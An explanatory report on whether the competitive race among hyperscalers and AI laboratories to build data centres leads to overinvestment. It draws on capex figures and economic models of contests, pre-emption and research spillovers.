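# Does the AI race waste capital? Competitive overinvestment and the venture logic behind it

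## How much is being spent on AI, and what would make it too much?

The AI race is the competition among a few companies to build the most capable artificial intelligence models and sell access to them. It is expensive because training models and answering customers' questions both require very large numbers of specialised chips. Four American companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta) expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026 on long-lived assets, mostly chips and the data centres that house them. This spending is called capital expenditure, or capex.

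These companies are spending partly because none of them wants to fall behind the others. Economists know of competitions in which rivals together spend more than the prize justifies, and critics suspect that AI is one. Defenders reply that AI is important enough to justify the spending, or that it is a venture bet, where most projects fail but the few that succeed earn enough to cover the losses. The disagreement is hard to settle, partly because people differ on what counts as "AI spending" and what "too much" means.

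### From the investor to the building site

AI laboratories develop the models. The best-known laboratories are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent Alphabet. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their compute (chips, data centres and electricity) from cloud companies. The largest owners of data centres, called hyperscalers, are Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and, in some counts, Oracle. Smaller firms such as CoreWeave, often called neoclouds, also buy AI chips and rent them out.

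When OpenAI uses an investor's dollar to rent compute from Amazon, that dollar becomes Amazon's revenue. The contracts behind such payments are large. Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at Wharton, and Jonathan Wachter, of the investment firm Point72, estimated the hyperscalers' investment from their filings in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (2026). They found that OpenAI had committed to use about two gigawatts of Amazon's own Trainium chips, starting in 2027, and that Anthropic had secured up to five. (The industry measures data centres by the electrical power they can draw.) The Wachters assume that a finished campus costs $10–15 billion per gigawatt, so OpenAI's two gigawatts alone would cost Amazon $20–30 billion.

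Amazon has to pay most of that before the rent comes in, so the money it spends on chips today comes mostly from its other sales, lenders and shareholders rather than from OpenAI. Alphabet also draws on a mix of sources. In the third quarter of 2026 its businesses brought in $42.3 billion of cash and its capex was $51.4 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss*. That quarter it also raised $28.7 billion by selling notes and $12.4 billion by selling shares.

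About 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure in that quarter went to servers and networking equipment, and 35% to data centres (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). The server money flows on to chip designers, above all Nvidia, and to makers of memory chips such as Samsung and SK Hynix. Nvidia's revenue reached $115.8 billion in its latest quarter, according to *Meta Aktienanalyse* (2026). Builders and suppliers of power equipment receive most of the remaining infrastructure money.

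The same dollar has now been recorded as funding for OpenAI, revenue for Amazon, capex for Amazon and revenue for Nvidia, so adding those figures together counts it four times. Capex is the safest single measure because each asset is recorded once, by its owner. Some money also returns to the company that invested it. Amazon (2026) reports past gains on its investments in Anthropic, and Anthropic is a large buyer of Amazon's compute.

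### What the totals include

Wachter and Wachter give the longest consistent series, which covers five firms. The figures through 2025 come from annual reports, and those for 2026 come mostly from forecasts that managers had published by the spring. No firm has issued formal guidance for 2027, so the last row is the Wachters' own estimate, based on contracts, leases and recent growth.

| Capex, $ billion | All five | Amazon | Alphabet | Microsoft | Meta | Oracle |
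|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 155 | 64 | 31 | 24 | 31 | 5 |
| 2023 | 150 | 53 | 32 | 28 | 28 | 9 |
| 2024 | 226 | 83 | 53 | 44 | 39 | 7 |
| 2025 | 381 | 132 | 91 | 65 | 72 | 21 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 755 | 200 | 180 | 175 | 135 | 65 |
| 2027 (estimate) | 1,090 | 285 | 255 | 250 | 195 | 105 |

Some of this spending is not for AI. The $150 billion or so of 2022 and 2023 also paid for warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud computing. Amazon still builds such things, and D'Innocenzio (2026) notes in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* that its plan for 2026 also covers robots, semiconductors and satellites. But AI accounts for most of the increase since 2023. The companies' fiscal years also differ. Microsoft's "2025" ended in June of that year and Oracle's in May, so in a boom the table lags slightly behind current spending.

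The five firms' capex rose from 0.6% of US GDP in 2022 to 1.2% in 2025, and the forecasts imply 2.4% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027. Wachter and Wachter put the peak of the late-1990s telecommunications boom at about 1.5%. The comparison is rough because the five firms' capex includes spending outside the United States.

Published totals differ for the third quarter of 2026, the latest in the series. Fitzgerald counts a little over $210 billion for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, 84% more than a year earlier. The Financial Times, whose figures Finance.ua relays, counts $207 billion for the same firms. Nearly all of the gap is Amazon, which Fitzgerald puts at $78.7 billion, including finance leases (long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases), and the newspaper puts at $75.8 billion. Microsoft's figure also depends on the measure used. It was $45.2 billion with finance leases,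 but cash capex was only $39.4 billion, according to 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026). Using the lower figure for both companies brings the quarter's total to roughly $201 billion.

Fitzgerald adds up the four firms' latest guidance for all of 2026: $220 billion for Amazon, $195–205 billion for Alphabet, $135–145 billion for Meta and $170 billion for Microsoft. The total is the $720–740 billion given in the opening paragraph, up from about $640 billion in January. It excludes Oracle. Adding the $65 billion that the Wachters assign to Oracle would bring the total for five firms to about $785–805 billion, about $30–50 billion above the Wachters' own spring total of $755 billion.

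Even the five-firm figure leaves out some spending. CoreWeave, three other neoclouds and the laboratory xAI spent about $41 billion in 2025. A hyperscaler that rents from CoreWeave records the payment as a running cost, so CoreWeave's capex can be added without double counting. Some of Oracle's customers buy their own chips and supply them to Oracle. The Wachters estimate that, at the height of the build-out, this makes the equipment in Oracle's data centres worth 1.3 to 2 times what its capex suggests. Meta will own only a fifth of two projects in Louisiana and Texas expected to cost $41 billion, and will lease the buildings once they are ready. A broad enough count gives a much larger total. In July 2026, Mint put spending by America's biggest technology companies at $450 billion in 2025 and $900 billion in 2026.

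The plans for 2027 are vaguer. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more". Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, told analysts that capex would "increase significantly", as quoted in TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter*, but put off the details until the next results. In Taiwan, 聯合新聞網's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* nonetheless puts Alphabet's capex above $300 billion. Fitzgerald thinks his four firms will probably spend a trillion dollars, and Mint's wider group would reach $1.4 trillion. SpaceX, which bought xAI in February, plans to raise its spending from $88.1 billion in 2026 to $278 billion. Oracle, by contrast, expects its capex to peak in this fiscal year and the next, according to CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears*.

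Some of the later spending is already committed. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's latest filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments that run past 2031. Purchase commitments make up $924 billion of that, compared with the $332 billion that Wachter and Wachter found in the March accounts. None of it counts as capex until Alphabet takes delivery. But to the extent that Alphabet cannot cancel, it has committed to the spending based on what it knew in 2026, whatever it learns about demand in 2028.

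### Four complaints that are easy to confuse

People who say that AI spending is too high may mean any of four things: that investors will lose money, that the machines will stand idle, that the decision to build was unwise given what was known at the time, or that society will get less out of the data centres than it gave up for them. These often occur together, which is presumably why people conflate them, but any one can be true without the others.

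Suppose a data centre costs 100 to build. Its owner receives what customers pay over its life, minus running costs. Other people may also gain (a customer who would have paid more than the price) or lose (a rival whose customers leave). The total benefit is the amount the owner receives plus other people's gains, minus their losses. Here are four possible outcomes.

| What happens | Total benefit expected at the start | Owner receives | Others gain or lose | Actual total benefit | Machines in use | The only true complaint |
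|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A price war | 130 | 80 | +50 | 130 | All | Investors lost money |
| Customers pay to reserve machines they rarely need | 130 | 110 | +20 | 130 | Half | Capacity stood idle |
| A long shot comes off | 66 | 200 | +100 | 300 | All | The decision was unwise |
| The service merely replaces a rival's | 130 | 110 | −50 | 60 | All | Society got less than it gave up |

In the price war, the owner loses 20 but customers gain 50, so the building was a bad investment for the owner but beneficial overall. The long shot had a one-in-ten chance of yielding 300 and a nine-in-ten chance of yielding 40, an average of 66 for an outlay of 100. It wasn't worth building at those odds, even though it ended up yielding 300. The last row is the reverse, a project that was worth attempting but produced less than it cost. At the start, it was equally likely to be a new service worth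 200 or a copy of an existing one worth 60, an average of 130. It turned out to be the copy, but the owner still makes a profit because much of the 110 it receives is money that the rival used to earn.

A private loss is money that investors fail to recover, whether or not others gained from what it paid for. Capital is wasted when resources are used up without giving anyone benefits worth their cost. Overinvestment is investment above the level that would maximise total expected benefit minus cost, given what people knew at the time. Idle capacity can be a sign of any of these, but it can also mislead, since a fire engine is worth having even though it is idle most of the day.

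Overinvestment is defined by the level of investment, so the test applies to the last data centre rather than the average one. Ten data centres may be worth their combined cost even if the tenth was a mistake. For a single company, the textbook rule, which Wachter and Wachter use, is to keep buying until the last unit of capital is expected to earn only its user cost, which is the return investors require plus the value the asset loses each year. The Wachters set depreciation at 25% a year. If investors want 10% (a round number, for illustration), a dollar's worth of equipment has to bring in 35 cents a year after running costs. The rule for society has the same form, except that it includes everyone's gains and losses instead of only the company's receipts.

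Wachter and Wachter then assume that the hyperscalers are following the rule, and calculate that productivity in the AI sector must have risen by a factor of about 2.7 for such investment to make sense. This is an estimate of what the companies must believe. It cannot show that they are right, because the calculation starts from the assumption that they are not overinvesting. The Wachters allow that if the boom does not come, the build-out "will be the largest misallocation of capital in history". Private losses would certainly be enormous in that case, and a great deal of capital would probably be wasted. Whether the companies had also overinvested would depend on the odds in 2026, because, as the Wachters say elsewhere in the paper, what matters is whether the investment was justified "at the time it is made".

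Much of the reassurance executives offer addresses only idle capacity. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors in October that customers were taking up new capacity almost as fast as Amazon could install it, and Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said that demand still exceeded supply. Both statements are probably true, and they are evidence against the idea that data centers are sitting empty. But the machines are fully in use in three of the four rows above, including the one where investors lose money and the one where society does.

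### Share prices, single firms and the industry

A share-price bubble is different from overbuilding. Shares are in a bubble when they trade for more than the profits a holder can reasonably expect would justify. On one day in July 2026 Microsoft's market value rose by $450 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *Amazon, Microsoft Double Down On AI Spending, Easing Chip Sector Concerns*; after the October results the big four together lost almost $900 billion. Neither move changed the number of data centres. Someone who buys shares at the top loses roughly what the seller gained, whereas an unneeded data centre has used up chips, copper and several years of electricians' work. A company with modestly priced shares can still overbuild out of its own cash. But bubbles and overbuilding feed each other, because a high share price makes new shares a cheap way to pay for construction, and Meta plans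 to sell up to $95 billion of them.

Whether investment is excessive also depends on whether one company or the whole industry is being judged. A company can build more capacity than its own customers will ever use while the industry as a whole is short of it. That company can then rent its surplus to a competitor. Microsoft already gets capacity from outside suppliers, and it spent less than planned in the third quarter because some of that capacity arrived late.

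The opposite case has no such remedy. Suppose that data centres cost 100 each, that the first three in a market yield benefits of 150 each, and that a fourth and a fifth would add only 40 each. Five companies build one apiece and split the customers equally. Total benefits are 530, and if the owners collect all of it, each receives 106 and makes a small profit. No company has made a mistake, given what the other four did, and none of their individual accounts would show a problem. Yet the last two data centres cost 200 and added only 80 in benefits, so the net benefit is 30 instead of the 150 that three would have produced.

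## Why can a race make firms spend more than is efficient?

The fifth company in the example above receives 106 from a data centre that adds only 40 to total benefits, because the other 66 is revenue that the first four owners would otherwise have had. Taking revenue from rivals gives a company a reason to keep building even after building more has stopped being worthwhile overall. How much it overspends depends on the rules of the competition. Under the rules economists have studied, the excess ranges from slight to the value of the entire prize.

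### Fighting over a fixed prize

The simplest model is a contest, in which every participant pays its costs whether or not it wins, and spending more raises its share of the prize or its chance of winning it. Economists first used it to study lobbying. Corchón's *The theory of contests* surveys the field and sets out the standard version, by the economist Gordon Tullock.

Suppose that n identical firms compete for a prize worth V. A firm that spends x, when all the firms together spend X, wins with probability x/X. Its expected profit is

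(x/X) · V − x.

An extra dollar raises the firm's chance of winning by (X − x)/X². The firm keeps adding dollars until the next one buys only a dollar's worth of extra chance:

V · (X − x)/X² = 1.

Identical firms end up spending the same amount, so X = nx. Putting that into the equation gives V(n − 1)/(n²x) = 1, and therefore

x = (n − 1)V/n².

As an illustration, take four firms and a prize of $1 trillion. Each firm spends 3/16 of the prize, or $187.5 billion, and together they spend $750 billion. Each has a one-in-four chance of winning, which is worth $250 billion on average, so its expected profit is $62.5 billion. (The total happens to be close to the four big companies' capex for 2026. That is an accident of round numbers, since nobody knows what the AI prize is worth.)

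If all four firms cut their budgets by nine-tenths, to $18.75 billion each, each would have the same chance of winning as before, and together they would save $675 billion. But an agreement to do this would be hard to keep. A firm that knew the other three were spending so little could spend about $181 billion and raise its chance of winning from 25% to 76%.

Economists call using up a prize in this way rent dissipation. Two firms use up half of the prize, four use up three-quarters, and ten use up nine-tenths. Each firm spends less as more join, but the total still rises. Corchón gives a more general formula for total spending, ε(n − 1)V/n, where n is the number of firms, V is the value of the prize, and ε measures how strongly spending affects the odds of winning. With ε at one-half, the four firms spend $375 billion rather than $750 billion. Budgets in the AI race should also be smaller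 if researchers' talent or an existing customer base decides much of the outcome.

The formula also applies if each firm receives a share of the prize instead of a chance at all of it. That is probably closer to cloud computing, where several sellers serve different customers at once.

### When the highest spender takes everything

Firms spend more on a race when a slight lead wins the whole prize. Such a race resembles an all-pay auction, in which everyone pays their bid but only the highest bidder gets the item. *The all-pay auction with complete information* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1996) shows how bidders behave when each knows what the item is worth to the others.

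No fixed set of budgets is stable. If two firms both plan to spend $500 billion on a $1 trillion prize, either can win outright by spending a dollar more. If one plans to spend nearly the full trillion, the other would rather spend nothing, in which case the first has no reason to spend so much. In equilibrium, both choose at random, with every amount between zero and $1 trillion equally likely. If the prize is worth V, a firm that spends x wins with probability x/V, so its average winnings equal its spending. Each firm spends $500 billion on average, so their average combined spending equals the value of the prize. Baye and colleagues prove that the average total is also V when more than two equally strong firms compete. The randomness can represent each firm's uncertainty about what the others will do, even though companies do not set budgets by lottery.

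Total spending can exceed the prize in a particular race even though it does not on average. According to *The incidence of overdissipation in rent-seeking contests*, this happens half the time with two firms and 44% of the time with a very large number of firms.

Firms spend less in total when the prize is worth more to some of them than to others. If the prize is worth $1,000 billion to the strongest firm, $800 billion to the second and less to everyone else, average total spending falls to $720 billion under the formulas that Baye and colleagues give. The strongest firm expects a profit of $200 billion, the second expects to break even, and the rest spend nothing.

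AI today looks more like the proportional contest than the auction, because customers still pay for the second-best model. But companies set budgets for the market they expect. In June the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, warned that the hyperscalers were making the same bet at once because they thought only a handful of firms would dominate (Fortune, 2026). Executives who believe this may spend as if they were in an auction, even if the market turns out to have room for several sellers.

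### A prize that grows with spending

Assuming a fixed prize makes AI spending look more wasteful than it is, because data centres produce something. Suppose instead that the industry's revenue, V, grows with total spending, X, but more and more slowly, for example V(X) = 2√X, with X in arbitrary units. The firms again divide the revenue in proportion to their spending.

If the firms acted as a single company, they would choose total spending X to maximise their joint surplus, which is revenue minus spending, or 2√X − X. A little more spending brings in 1/√X per unit, which equals its cost of 1 when X = 1. Revenue is then 2, and the joint surplus is 1.

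A racing firm that spends x receives x/X of the revenue, which comes to 2x/√X. It keeps spending until one more unit brings in only one unit of revenue for itself:

2/√X − x/(X√X) = 1.

With n identical firms, x = X/n. The left side becomes (2 − 1/n)/√X, so

X = (2 − 1/n)².

For four firms, X = 1.75², or about 3.06. Revenue is 3.5, and the joint surplus is only about 0.44.

| Firms | Total spending | Revenue | Joint surplus |
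|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 3.06 | 3.5 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 3.61 | 3.8 | 0.19 |
| Very many | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Suppose four firms each spend 0.25, the best amount for the group. If one of them spends another dollar, its own revenue rises by $1.75, but the industry's rises by only $1. The other 75 cents comes from its rivals. Because each firm can gain this way, total spending rises to 3.06, where the last dollar adds only 57 cents to the industry's revenue. The industry still earns about 14% more than it spends.

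The threefold excess depends on the assumption that revenue grows with the square root of spending. If revenue were X^0.8/0.8, which levels off more slowly, joint profit would still peak at X = 1, but four racing firms would spend about 2.4 and lose half of their surplus instead of more than half. In both cases the excess is well above the roughly 50% that *The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper, estimates from company accounts and disclosed deals. The example also counts only the firms' profits, so X = 1 is the level a cartel would choose, and customers might well prefer the race.

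### Duplicated research and surplus firms

Some of the spending in a race makes the discovery come sooner. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, modelled firms that compete to make a discovery. Each firm's investment determines its chance of succeeding each year, and the first to succeed takes the prize. As more firms join, each invests less, but the discovery is still expected sooner. Loury found that money is wasted because each firm invests too much, ignoring the harm to its rivals' chances, and because too many firms take part.

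A simplified version shows how large the second problem can be. Suppose each laboratory makes the discovery at a constant rate of 0.2 a year, so a laboratory working alone would take five years on average. The prize is worth $1 trillion on the day of the discovery, and investors discount the future at 10% a year. The table gives values in billions of today's dollars.

| Laboratories | Average wait (years) | Value of the prize today | Added by the last laboratory | Expected receipts of each |
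|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 667 | 667 | 667 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 800 | 133 | 400 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 857 | 57 | 286 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 889 | 32 | 222 |
| 9 | 0.6 | 947 | 6 | 105 |

If joining the race costs each laboratory $100 billion, the best number of laboratories is two, because a third would bring the discovery forward by less than a year and add only $57 billion to its value. But the third expects to receive $286 billion, so it joins. Laboratories keep joining until there are nine, with a combined profit of $47 billion, compared with $600 billion for two.

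AI differs from this example in ways that reduce the waste. A laboratory that comes second still has a model to sell, and it can use its chips to serve customers after the race. On the other hand, the example assumes that each laboratory's chance of success is independent of the others'. If they all try the same approach, an extra laboratory adds even less.

Too many firms can enter a market even when there is no winner. *Free entry and social inefficiency* (Mankiw and Whinston, 1986) studies ordinary markets in which each firm pays a fixed cost to start. It shows that too many firms enter when they sell the same product, charge more than the cost of making one more unit, and lose sales when a newcomer arrives, which is called business stealing. An entrant counts all its sales as a gain, although some only replace other firms' sales.

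In one example, demand is a straight line and each firm chooses how much to produce, taking its rivals' output as given. Seven firms enter when three would be best for society, and twenty-six enter when eight would be best. With seven firms instead of three, society loses only 7.8% of the most it could have gained from the market, partly because the extra competition lowers prices. If the firms tacitly keep prices at the monopoly level instead, customers gain nothing from extra entrants, and the loss approaches half of the potential gain as the cost of entry becomes small.

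When an entrant offers a different product, customers benefit by more than they pay for it. Mankiw and Whinston show that this benefit can outweigh business stealing and leave a market with too few firms rather than too many. The argument that too many firms enter AI is therefore strongest for near-identical chatbots and rented chips, and weaker for a laboratory that attempts something the others do not, such as a model for designing drugs.

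### Building before anyone else does

A race can also waste money by making firms build too early. Suppose two firms are deciding when to enter a market, and whichever enters first will earn $60 billion more than the other because customers rarely switch. Each year that a firm enters before the market is ready costs it $10 billion in idle machines and more expensive chips. A firm without a rival would wait until the market was ready. But if one of two rivals plans to wait, the other can enter a year early, pay $10 billion and take the $60 billion advantage. The first would then prefer to enter two years early, and so on. The process stops at six years, when entering early costs as much as the advantage of being first is worth.

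In *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) found that when two firms can pre-empt each other, the threat of being overtaken leaves the leader no better off than the follower. This result does not generally extend to markets with more firms. If the advantage of going first is small enough, the two firms can also both wait until a later date that suits them better.

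Uncertainty makes rushing more expensive, because a firm that waits can learn whether demand is real. Suppose a data centre costs 100 and will be worth either 160 or 60, with equal odds. Building now yields an expected profit of 10. Waiting to find out, and building only if the value is 160, yields an expected profit of 30 (a 50% chance of making 60, ignoring the cost of delay). But if a rival would take the market in the meantime, waiting yields nothing, so the firm builds now and has a 50% chance of ending up with a data centre worth only 60.

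The economist Steven Grenadier applied similar reasoning to property developers in 1996. Lv and Fan's *Overbuilding and development cascades under irrational expectations* describes his model as showing that rational decisions can leave a property market with too many buildings. *Real Options, Preemption, and the Dynamics of Industry Investments* concludes that when two firms are building capacity in a new industry, the first investment comes earlier and is riskier than would be best for society.

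Other assumptions reverse the result. Dai, Jiang and Wang (2023), in *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty with First- and Second-mover Advantages*, gave the second firm lower costs than the first and found that both firms then delay, each hoping the other will invest first. *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments* describes a growing market in which, under a broad range of realistic conditions, firms do not compete away their profits, though they may build at the wrong time. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, found that even a tiny lead may make rivals give up the race unless they can leap ahead.

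In AI, pre-emption seems to make more sense for sites and power connections than for chips. A good site with a large grid connection is scarce, and a company that secures one keeps it from its competitors for decades. Chips lose value quickly, and a firm that buys them a year later may get better ones for the same money. Most of Alphabet's infrastructure spending goes on equipment rather than buildings, so a company could in principle secure land and power early and delay the larger expense. It would still lose any customers who wanted capacity in the meantime.

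### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

Commentators often compare the AI race to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. *The AI Investment Cycle* (Goswami, 2026), a discussion paper from the Takshashila Institution, makes this comparison. It argues that heavy investment is the best choice for any large AI firm whatever the others do, because falling behind threatens the firm's existence while overinvesting costs only money.

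Some contests have this structure. Suppose two firms divide $1 trillion in proportion to their spending, and each can either hold back and spend $100 billion or build heavily and spend $250 billion. The table shows one firm's profit, in billions of dollars.

| | Its rival holds back | Its rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 400 | 186 |
| It builds | 464 | 250 |

Building is better by $64 billion in both columns, so both firms build. Each makes $250 billion, although each would have made $400 billion if both had held back. For this to be a prisoner's dilemma, building must be the better reply to either choice by the rival, and both firms must be worse off when both build than when both hold back.

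The first requirement fails if copying the leader costs little enough. Suppose a firm that holds back can copy the leader's methods and win an extra $100 billion from new customers. It then makes $286 billion when its rival builds, more than the $250 billion it would make by building too. Each firm still does best by building alone, but if its rival builds, it should now hold back. If the extra $100 billion came from the leader's customers instead, the leader would make only $364 billion and neither firm would build. Goswami notes that open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) come close to the best ones at a fraction of the training cost. He uses this to argue that India should adapt such models rather than compete at the frontier, but a company could reason the same way.

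A firm with high costs may do better to leave the race. In the proportional contest, Corchón's condition implies that a fourth firm should spend nothing if it must pay at least 1.5 times as much as three equal rivals for the same effect. At 1.25 times, it would still compete, but with a 12% chance of winning and an expected profit of 1.4% of the prize. The all-pay auction is harder on high-cost firms, as the example with one strong firm showed. In *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, Naudé and Dimitri (2018) modeled the race to build an AI as generally capable as a person as an all-pay contest, and concluded that only the most competitive teams would take part.

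Companies also choose how much to spend, which the two-option table leaves out. In Corchón's two-firm contest, a firm's best budget rises with its rival's until the rival spends a quarter of the prize, then falls to zero when the rival spends the whole prize. "Always spend more" is therefore not a dominant strategy, and if one company announces a large enough budget, another may cut back.

The second requirement, that mutual building leaves the firms worse off, holds only if they are already spending enough. With the growing prize, four firms that together spend 0.25 would all gain by raising the total to 1. People who think AI is still short of computing power are in effect saying that AI firms would also all gain by spending more.

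Goswami's claim about the stakes is also doubtful for some of the firms. Microsoft could write off many data centres and survive, but a laboratory that depends on outside funding might not survive either overinvesting or falling behind. Goswami compares OpenAI and Anthropic to the telecoms companies that borrowed heavily to lay fibre in the 1990s and went bankrupt. The prisoner's dilemma seems a fair description of hyperscalers with similar costs and products, but a poor one of the whole industry.

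### Forgetting that rivals are building too

In all of these models, the firms understand the race they are in. A firm that expected to lose money would stay out, so the firms' joint surplus cannot fall below zero on average. The BIS has nevertheless warned that AI exuberance and competitive pressure could make total payoffs smaller than total costs, according to American Banker's *AI boom could cause the next economic crash, BIS warns*. Bad luck could cause such a loss in a particular case, but it would happen on average only if firms were too optimistic or wanted something other than profit.

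Firms can be too optimistic when demand is high because they overlook how much their competitors will also invest. Robin Greenwood and Samuel Hanson found signs of this among ships that carry cargoes such as coal and grain in *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment* (2015). When these ships were earning a lot, their prices rose and owners ordered many new ones. Earnings fell after the new ships arrived, and people who had bought during the boom got low returns. Greenwood and Hanson could explain the pattern with a model in which owners expected changes in demand to last longer than they did and partly ignored the ships their competitors would order in response. In the model, fairly modest mistakes were enough to cause large swings in prices and investment.

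The growing-prize example shows how such a mistake adds to the race. When four firms predict one another correctly, each spends about 0.77 and expects the other three to spend about 2.30 in total. Suppose instead that each expects the others to spend only 1.5, about a third less. Each firm then expects less competition, so its best budget rises to about 1.03. Total spending comes to 4.14 and revenue to 4.07. The race alone had cut the joint surplus from 1 to 0.44, and the mistake turns that surplus into a small loss.

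Participants in laboratory contests often spend more than the theory predicts. *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* cites experiments that trace this to impulsiveness, enjoyment of winning, and a wish to do better than others. Participants overspend less when they share the prize in proportion to their spending than when they enter a lottery for it. Selection may also contribute, since experiments described in *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025) suggest that overconfident people are more likely to choose competitive settings. This could apply to the people who run AI companies, who have chosen such a setting, but it is hard to know how much any of these findings apply to companies with finance departments and boards.

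If each company knew exactly what the others were building, it should make fewer mistakes like the shipowners', but it would still have an incentive to spend to take rivals' customers. The largest AI companies already publish their capex forecasts, which might make them less likely than shipowners to overlook one another's investments. But shipowners could look up how many ships were on order, and that did not prevent the pattern Greenwood and Hanson found.

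Their evidence covered several decades of booms and busts, so they could check whether disappointing returns followed heavy investment. The AI build-out has not yet been through a full cycle. Until it has, high spending by every company at once could result from a correct understanding of the race, a failure to count rivals' data centres, or a mixture of the two.

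## Is spending still too high once benefits to everyone else are counted?

So far this report has judged a race by the firms' own profits. But a company that builds too much usually has to cut its prices to keep its machines in use, which benefits customers, and rivals can learn from its research. Spending that is too high for the industry's profits can therefore be about right for society, or even too low.

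### The BIS estimate

In *The AI investment race*, BIS economist Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul estimates the excess by modeling AI investment as a contest over time for a few dominant positions. Every firm's investment advances the technology, but a few winners collect most of the rewards, so each firm invests more than its contribution to the technology is worth. In the paper's conservative baseline, investment is roughly 1.5 times the efficient level, which is the 50% excess mentioned earlier. When demand is less elastic, it is about three times that level.

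If these ratios applied to the roughly $730 billion that the four big companies plan to spend in 2026, the efficient amount would be about $490 billion in the first case and $240 billion in the second. These are rough estimates, because some of the $730 billion is unrelated to AI and the model covers the whole build-out rather than a single year.

The efficient level of spending is the level justified by the technology's social returns, which exclude revenue that firms take from each other. That level can still be high. Rungcharoenkitkul writes that potential demand is "clearly vast and could justify a substantial expansion in computational power", as quoted in PYMNTS's *BIS Warns That AI Debt Could Turn Boom to Bust* (2026).

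Demand is elastic if a small price cut brings in many more sales. An industry that doubles its capacity has to find buyers for twice as much computing, and normally has to lower the price to do so. If demand is elastic, a small cut is enough and revenue grows almost as fast as capacity. Otherwise, the price falls a long way and revenue hardly grows, so most of what a new data centre earns is money that existing ones lose.

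The growing-prize example from the previous section is much simpler than the BIS model, but it shows the same effect. The table assumes that each dollar of spending buys the same amount of computing. Its middle row is the original square-root case.

| Extra sales from a 1% price cut | Extra industry revenue if capacity doubles | Spending by four racing firms (1 = best for their joint profit) |
|---|---|---|
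| 5% | 74% | 2.4 |
| 2% | 41% | 3.1 |
| 1.25% | 15% | 5.7 |

### If AI disappoints

The BIS also used Rungcharoenkitkul's model for a chart in its *Annual Economic Report 2026*. The chart plots the AI sector's "net economic surplus" against the total capex that firms commit between 2025 and 2030, from $2 trillion to $4.5 trillion. In the "AI delivers" scenario, firms receive all the revenue they hoped for. In "AI disappoints", productivity is 50% lower, some of the financing partnerships between hyperscalers and laboratories break up, and indebted firms have to sell assets cheaply. The BIS concludes that the surplus shrinks as competition pushes capex up, and that it could become negative in adverse scenarios.

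Actual spending may exceed the range shown on that chart. The Wachters' figures for five hyperscalers add up to $2.2 trillion for 2025 to 2027, and at the 2027 rate the total would pass $4.5 trillion early in 2030. Analysts at JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs expect AI-related spending to approach $6 trillion by 2030, according to The Business Times' *AI investment race could turn debt-fuelled boom to bust*.

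The growing-prize example shows why a bigger build-out is more fragile. If the four firms spend a total of 1, they expect revenue of 2, so they still break even if revenue is half that. If they race and spend 3.06, they expect revenue of 3.5. A shortfall of one-eighth then wipes out their surplus, and if revenue is halved they lose 1.31.

But the surplus in the BIS chart is revenue minus capex and debt service. It leaves out what customers gain beyond the price they pay, and it counts interest as a loss even though lenders receive it. So it is a reasonable measure of whether the industry can cover its costs, but a poor measure of wasted capital. If the estimate of 1.5 relies on a similar measure of value, spending is less than 50% too high for society as a whole, and may not be too high at all.

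### What others gain from research

Most economists who study innovation worry that private firms spend too little on it, because the benefits spill over to other people. According to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*, the economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators outside farming have kept only about 2.2% of the total surplus from their innovations since the Second World War. They capture about 7% at first, then lose that share as their advantage wears off.

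Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, concluded that most of the benefits of technological change between 1948 and 2001 went to consumers, and blamed the 1990s bubble in technology shares on investors who overlooked this. In an example from the NBER summary, faster productivity growth in the "new economy" adds about $75 billion a year to social surplus at first. If technology companies could keep 90% of the gains, their value would rise by $6 trillion, close to the actual rise in their shares between 1995 and 2000. If they kept 2.2%, the same calculation would justify a rise of only about $150 billion.

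This is discouraging for someone deciding whether to buy AI shares but good news for society, because investors may be paying for benefits that mostly go to others.

Spillovers have to be weighed against business stealing. A firm's research tends to help companies that work on similar technology and to hurt companies that sell similar products. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen measured both effects in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (2013). To isolate the effect of research, they used changes in federal and state tax incentives, which lead firms to do more research for reasons unrelated to how promising it looks. They found that the help was considerably larger than the harm, and that the social return on research was at least twice the private return.

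The result does not seem to come only from slow-moving industries. An earlier version of the study (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2007), using data from 1980 to 2001, found spillovers within three high-tech sectors. *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2018) extended the data to 2015 and found that the ratio of social to private returns had risen from about 3 to about 4. The 2013 study found lower social returns for small firms, because they work in technological niches. AI laboratories, by contrast, work on methods that thousands of other companies use, so their research may spill over more than most.

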